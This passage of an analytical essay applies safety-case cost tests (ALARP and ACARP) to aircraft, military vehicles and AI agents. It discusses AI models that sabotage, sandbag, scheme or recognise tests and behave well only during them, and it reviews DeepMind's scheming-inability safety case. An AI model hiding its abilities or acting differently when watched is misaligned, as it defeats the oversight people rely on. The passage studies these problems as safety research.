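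An example with invented figures shows what such reviews can achieve. There is a 5% chance that a type of aircraft has a flaw that destroys one aircraft in every 10,000 flights, on average, and the fleet makes 2,000 flights a year. The chance that the flaw destroys an aircraft within five years is about 3.2%. If engineers settled the question after one year and grounded the fleet if they found the flaw, the chance would fall to about 0.9%.

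But a review based only on a year without accidents would barely reduce the doubt. Even with the flaw, the fleet has about an 82% chance of getting through the year safely, so a clean year lowers the doubt only from 5% to about 4.1%. After five clean years it would still be 1.9%. The reviewers should ask what anyone has learned since the last review. If nobody has learned anything, somebody should explain why the planned work hasn't happened.

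It also matters what happens to a clearance when nobody acts. If it lapses, the people who want to keep flying have to get it renewed, whereas if it continues, reviewers have to find the time and courage to stop it. Under the draft rules, full clearance is expected within five years, but there may not be enough evidence by then, so officials are referred to a separate procedure for continuing. That procedure should get harder each time a project uses it, or projects will take ten years to reach full clearance instead of five.

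Some doubts need attention as soon as they arise rather than on a set date. The Ministry of Defence lists changes that should lead to a revised safety case, including accidents, inspection findings, new uses and operation beyond the original design life. The rule is stronger for counter-evidence that undermines an accepted argument. People should then question the validity of the whole case and reassess the system, and they may have to take it out of service. The ministry also rightly points out that the age of equipment is more about what people know of its condition, and how that changes, than about years. There may be less doubt about a ten-year-old vehicle that engineers inspect every month than about a two-year-old one that nobody has opened.

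Restrictions can reduce the harm while a deficit remains. For example, the commander might allow the driverless vehicle to move only at walking pace. When a project goes ahead with such caveats, the ministry asks the official in charge to consider how to inform the people who need to know, how to enforce the caveats, and whether they create new hazards or interact badly with each other. A slow vehicle might block the only road out of a danger area. The ministry warns against deciding on caveats in a hurry to meet a milestone, and wants a plan for removing them. Without one, people may stop noticing a restriction that nobody can explain any more.

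### What the people exposed are owed

None of these signatures belongs to the soldiers on the exercise. Asking for their consent would be one way to justify the risk to them. In spaceflight, the Space Industry Act bars a company from carrying a passenger who has not consented to the risks. But it does not require consent from the people living under the flight path, because a launch would be impossible if any one of them could stop it. The law protects them by relying on the regulator to judge that the risk is ALARP and acceptable.

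It is harder to consent to a deficit than to a known risk. American rules on commercial spaceflight require a company to tell passengers in writing what the known hazards are and that there are also unknown ones. The company must also tell them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe to carry them. The warning about unknown hazards is honest, but it tells a passenger little. It would be far more useful to hear that nobody has tested the escape system at high speed. Similarly, a patient choosing between insulin pumps could get some use from knowing that nobody has checked one of them for infinite loops, even without a probability.

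Soldiers can't refuse as freely as a space tourist can, so their agreement would count for less. It also wouldn't release their employer from its duty, because workers in Britain can't sign away their protection under the 1974 Act. But soldiers who know that the vehicle can stray after losing its signal can keep their distance. Whoever accepts a deficit should therefore at least tell the people at risk about it whenever knowing would help them protect themselves, unless secrecy makes that impossible.

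For everyone else, representation is more practical than consent. When the American forces test equipment before it enters service, the user representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed, and must be of equivalent standing to the person accepting the risk, so a junior officer doesn't have to contradict a general. But the command may want the equipment badly, and that interest differs from a private's interest in getting home safely. The British rule on risks of wider concern involves the Secretary of State, who answers to Parliament, though a minister is far removed from the people living next to an airfield.

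Representatives also need to see the safety information that concerns the people they represent. The Ministry of Defence says that other government departments, safety regulators and "authorised public representatives" should generally be able to inspect unclassified safety documents. In practice, someone outside the project would need to know which document to ask for. A short public list of the serious deficits, with an owner and an expiry date for each, would be more useful than access to thousands of pages.

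A representative should have more than a right to be consulted, which is easy to ignore, but less than a veto, which would let one frightened or stubborn person cancel an exercise that most of the others would accept. The approach suggested for assessors would work here too. If the soldiers' representative objected in writing to the unmeasured drift, the commander could no longer accept it alone and would have to explain it to a superior. The superior might still approve the exercise, but would probably ask how much a skid trial would cost.

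## Does the criterion work for AI systems?

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that edits its customers' software, but isn't sure that the agent will never sabotage any of it. The agent has completed 300 test tasks without trouble, so a sabotage rate much above 1 in 100 is hard to believe. Another 2,700 clean runs would lower that figure to about 1 in 1,000. The company can weigh the cost of those runs against their benefit, much as the developers of an insulin pump can for their dosing software. (The figures for this agent are invented.)

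The company may also doubt whether the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. An agent that recognises tests and behaves well only during them would pass all 3,000 runs, so passing them is no evidence against this possibility. No known method can settle this doubt, however much the company spends.

AI developers recognise that models may undermine safety tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a standard for preventing sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic expects to keep meeting that standard but does not guarantee it, since models may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently in safety tests from how it would under real conditions. OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes this, or else to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model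 can do.

### When nobody knows how to look

The formula for pricing evidence gives a strange result for such doubts because an investigation's benefit depends on its chance of detecting the problem. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent has a given problem, which would cause £50 million of harm. Retraining the agent would cost £1 million, and any investigation would cost £200,000.

| Investigation | Chance of detecting the problem | Sacrifice | Benefit | Ratio |
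|---|---|---|---|---|
| More runs, to find sabotage that also happens in tests | 90% | £218,000 | £900,000 | 0.2 |
| A weak method for finding sabotage that happens only outside tests | 5% | £201,000 | £50,000 | 4.0 |
| A very weak method for the same problem | 1% | £200,200 | £10,000 | 20 |
| More runs, for the same problem | 0% | £200,000 | £0 | No limit |

The expected harm is £1 million in every row. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must pay for the first two investigations and may refuse the others. The harder a problem is to detect, the easier it is to justify not looking for it. This is right as a rule about spending on evidence, because nobody should pay for tests that cannot find anything. But a good reason not to pay for a test doesn't show that the doubt is acceptable, and a company could easily claim that it does.

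York's rule that cost cannot excuse an intolerable deficit guards against that mistake. The company can restrict the agent, delay the release until somebody invents a better method, or accept the doubt if it is tolerable.

The cost test still applies to a restriction. Suppose the company could require a human engineer to approve every change the agent makes. This would cost the company £6 million in lost sales and prevent 90% of the harm. If the chance of hidden sabotage is 2%, the ratio is 6.7 and the company must impose the restriction. If the chance is 1%, the ratio is 13.3 and the company may refuse. Programmers who disagree about the chance of an infinite loop can look at similar routines that somebody has checked. Past models are less help in estimating the chance of sabotage, because some that passed their tests may have had the same hidden problem, and nobody would know unless they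 caught it in use.

The University of York's advice to ease restrictions with experience is also harder to follow here, because an agent that recognises tests might recognise a trial period too.

Delay is useful only if people use the time to look for a method. Suppose a method that detects 80% of hidden sabotage would cost £20 million to develop. Used on this agent alone, it would prevent £800,000 of harm, or 4% of its cost, so the company could refuse to fund it. If developers could use it on 40 similar models, it would prevent £32 million of harm. Companies that apply a cost test only to their own products will undervalue this kind of research, and they would do better to share the cost.

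If the company neither restricts nor delays, it has to accept the doubt. ACARP then requires a written justification but gives little help in deciding whether it is good enough.

### DeepMind's way round the problem

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. The argument is meant to hold even if the model has such a goal, so that DeepMind does not have to predict what the model would do when nobody is watching.

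DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth (the ability to get round human oversight) at the level of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then uses five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to argue that the model does not have both.

This resembles HSE's precautionary approach, in which the developer assumes the worst about whatever is uncertain and shows that people would be safe anyway. If it works, DeepMind can test for ability instead of having to settle a question that nobody can answer.

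Sandbagging could bring the original doubt back, since a model that hid its abilities would also do badly on the tests. A model probably has to recognise a test before it can fail it on purpose, so this is less of a worry when a model is weak in every ability related to awareness. But low scores alone do not show whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it, and the argument gets weaker as models improve.

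### What outside reviewers made of it

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by six people, who each worked about one day a week for three months. The reviewers judged the case by Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield helped to create. Under this method, developers work until no credible doubt could change the conclusion. DeepMind had not claimed to follow it.

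The reviewers recommend that, for a safety-critical system, somebody should assess, communicate and accept the risk from each remaining doubt. DeepMind had listed several important doubts but maintained that its conclusion would hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, but found that it had neither quantified them nor explained why they were acceptable.

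This is a fair criticism if DeepMind relied on the case when it released the model, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had. They thought the case might be only research, and a researcher can reasonably publish a list of open doubts without accepting any of them on anyone's behalf. However, DeepMind cited the case in its public document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers might well have thought that the release depended on it.

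The doubts would have been hard to quantify. The reviewers tried to weigh DeepMind's evidence by asking how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They decided against publishing numbers because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did the work found the exercise useful, but not its output. Instead, the reviewers stated in words that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on these particular tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. DeepMind could also have explained its own doubts in words.

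Many of the other gaps would have been easy to close. DeepMind's case does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell if that meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also did not know if the claim covered only the model or also the tools and memory that people might attach to it. Somebody at DeepMind could probably have settled each point in an afternoon, so under ACARP the effort required does not justify leaving deficits like these in place.

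The review was also cheap. Its four person-months of work cost $80,000, assuming $20,000 a month for each person. With a factor of 10, a developer could refuse such a review because of its cost only if it had less than a 1 in 125,000 chance of preventing $1 billion of harm.

Some of the reviewers' findings concern the reasoning, not missing information. The reviewers dispute that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted 8.5 million computers in 2024 and may have cost more than $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. Nobody had to hide the update, because ordinary checks failed to stop it. This is a good objection to the claim that normal oversight prevents severe harm. Their second example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a software error, but that loss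 is less than half the reviewers' own threshold.

The doubt about sandbagging could not be settled quickly. The reviewers object that DeepMind gives no proof that the model was not sandbagging, and argue that behavioural tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision. They also write that if a case has unmitigated doubts, "the residual risks cannot be accepted". Taken literally, this is much stricter than ACARP, because a company could not use a model unless it had dealt with the possibility of sandbagging in some way. The reviewers want some of the support to come from evidence about how the developer built the model and manages its people, as in aviation and nuclear power.

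Time is a further difficulty. DeepMind limits its conclusion to immediate successors of the model within four months, and the reviewers point out that developers are working to improve some of the abilities the model is supposed to lack, such as situational awareness, which makes an AI agent more useful. A three-month review would take up most of the time the case is valid, and the company would then have to pay for fresh evidence. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review but does not appear to have published a reply.

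### How close do AI researchers come to a cost test?

Stephen Barrett, who led the review, had already applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated that, for a fragment of the argument with only seven parts, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in judgements about the future. If a full case had 100 independent parts at 99.3% each, the chance that all were true would be only about 50%.

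They add that the result depends on how the argument is built. If two different lines of argument supported the same claim, the developer might need less confidence in each, though only if the two did not share a flaw.

To make the estimates more repeatable, Barrett and colleagues had language models simulate a panel of experts. A developer could rerun such a panel and get a similar answer, which is hard to do with busy specialists. But agreement among copies of one model is not much like agreement among independent experts, and it would be odd to rely on AI systems to estimate how likely AI systems are to deceive their testers.

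Barrett and colleagues rank doubts for investigation by how much each could affect confidence in the conclusion and the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be justified, and how much effort it would take to resolve. These are nearly the same quantities as in ACARP's cost test, but Barrett and colleagues use them to decide which doubt to investigate first, not which to leave in place.

They do think that a confidence figure could help engineers decide when to stop work on less critical systems. For the most critical, it may be clear that "maximum assurance effort will always be necessary". But a company can always pay for another 10,000 test runs, so somebody still has to decide what the maximum is. Requiring maximum effort also gives no guidance on a doubt that effort cannot reduce.

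Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) come closer to a cost test in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They work at York, where researchers wrote the 2009 guidance, and they recommend ALARP to AI developers. Even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to produce an infinite risk, they note, because the harm is so large, but they suggest that ALARP eases this problem. A "risk owner" who finds that further reduction would be grossly disproportionate might deploy the system anyway.

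ALARP does not solve that problem by itself, because somebody first has to put a finite value on the catastrophe. If the harm were infinite, any safeguard that made it slightly less likely would have infinite value, and no cost could be grossly disproportionate. At UKOPA's £2.5 million per death, the deaths of 8 billion people would be valued at £20,000 trillion. A safeguard that cut the chance of this by 1 in a billion would then be worth £20 million, and with a disproportion factor of 10 a company would have to pay up to £200 million for it. Nobody can measure a change of 1 in a billion in the chance of extinction, so whether the safeguard was required would depend almost entirely on a guess.

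Under HSE's framework, a duty holder can rely on gross disproportion only if the risk is below the unacceptable level. A developer would have to show that it is before using gross disproportion to justify deployment.

Feakins and colleagues apply ALARP to risks, not to gaps in evidence. In one of their examples, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that a training method had cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But those rates were measured in tests, and if some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests, the rate in real use could be higher. Under ALARP, the developer would consider whether the remaining risk was worth reducing further, while ACARP would also require it to consider whether to believe the measured rate.

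They criticise AI safety cases for relying too much on tests of the finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash during testing. Evidence from a model's development might likewise reduce some doubts that tests cannot settle. For example, a record of what developers rewarded during training might show whether anything in training encouraged a model to behave well only in tests.

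### Who accepts the doubt now?

According to Feakins and colleagues, the risk owner decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. At the leading AI companies, the risk owner is usually a senior executive.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | The chief executive or somebody they designate |
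| Who advises | Internal experts and usually some trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints |
| Role of the board | Sees every approved risk report, and must approve some of them | Oversees decisions and may reverse them |
| How staff can object | Report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish | Raise concerns about possible breaches or about how the policy works |

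OpenAI states that its leadership accepts "any residual risks". The Safety Advisory Group can find that safeguards are insufficient or request further evidence, but it cannot "filibuster", because the leadership may decide without it. This is much like York's division of labour, in which experts judge the evidence and managers accept the doubt. A British defence project that keeps overruling its advisers needs someone more senior to endorse its reasons, but OpenAI's leadership does not. Only the board is above the leadership, which also chooses its own advisers.

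Google (2026) says a Launch Review forum approves the release of new Google DeepMind models. Google DeepMind (2025) says a separate Responsibility and Safety Council reviews safety assessments.

Anthropic requires extra approval when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must then both approve the risk report. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed the Trust to request an outside review. Otherwise, an outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

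None of these conditions depends on how much Anthropic doubts its own evidence. Suppose its staff concluded that a new model might be recognising most of their tests, but made no comparison with rivals. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could accept that doubt themselves, and the board and the Trust would hear about it afterwards. It would be better if accepting serious doubt about the tests also required the board's approval. Anthropic does share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, so a doubt its experts had written down would be hard to hide inside the company.

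Neither company uses a test of gross disproportion. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its advisers try to recommend steps that reduce the risk with as little disruption to the business as possible. Anthropic explains in each report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is a different comparison from ALARP's. If a model brought £100 million of benefits and £20 million of expected harm, its benefits would exceed its risks even if the company had refused to spend £100,000 on a precaution that would prevent £5 million of that harm. Anthropic's policy also commits it to particular safeguards, but comparing benefits with risks would not reveal a missing safeguard.

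Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories set criteria for acceptable risk, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The margin makes doubt count against a release, but the company decides how large the margin is. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate framework how its practices fit the code and a Californian law, and says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

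### When a rival is less careful

Both companies let their competitors' position or conduct affect the precautions they take. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument for safety, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic could call the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still proceed.

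This has some logic under ALARP, because the benefit of a safeguard is the harm it actually prevents. Suppose two companies sell similar models that criminals could use to do £10 million of harm in total, and a safeguard would cost each company £8 million. If only one company adopts it, nearly all the criminals switch to the other, and the safeguard prevents perhaps £500,000 of harm. The cost is then 16 times the benefit, so with a factor of 10 that company may refuse. If both adopt it, they spend £16 million to prevent £10 million of harm, and the cost is only 1.6 times the benefit. Each company can therefore justify refusing a safeguard that the test would require of them together. Anthropic recognises this as a collective problem and thinks outside bodies, probably regulators, should eventually judge every leading developer's argument for safety.

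Competition is a weaker reason to accept missing evidence than to accept missing safeguards. A rival's carelessness may reduce the harm that one company's safeguards can prevent, but it does not make that company's tests more reliable. A company that uses competition to justify a release should still have to report how much it doubts its evidence.

### When a model fails its tests

Suppose a developer is about to release a model when internal tests show that it does not reliably stay within its authorised limits. If the developer cancelled the release, it would be responding more to counter-evidence than to residual doubt. The tests would have found a problem, so the developer would not have to decide how far to trust a clean result.

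The decision would be harder if the developer retrained the model and it then passed. The model might have learned to stay within its limits, or it might have learned to recognise the tests and behave well only during them. If the retraining used the same tests, a pass would be weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt. The developer could reduce this doubt with little effort by keeping some tests out of the retraining and using them only for the final check, although a model that had learned to recognise tests in general might still pass them.
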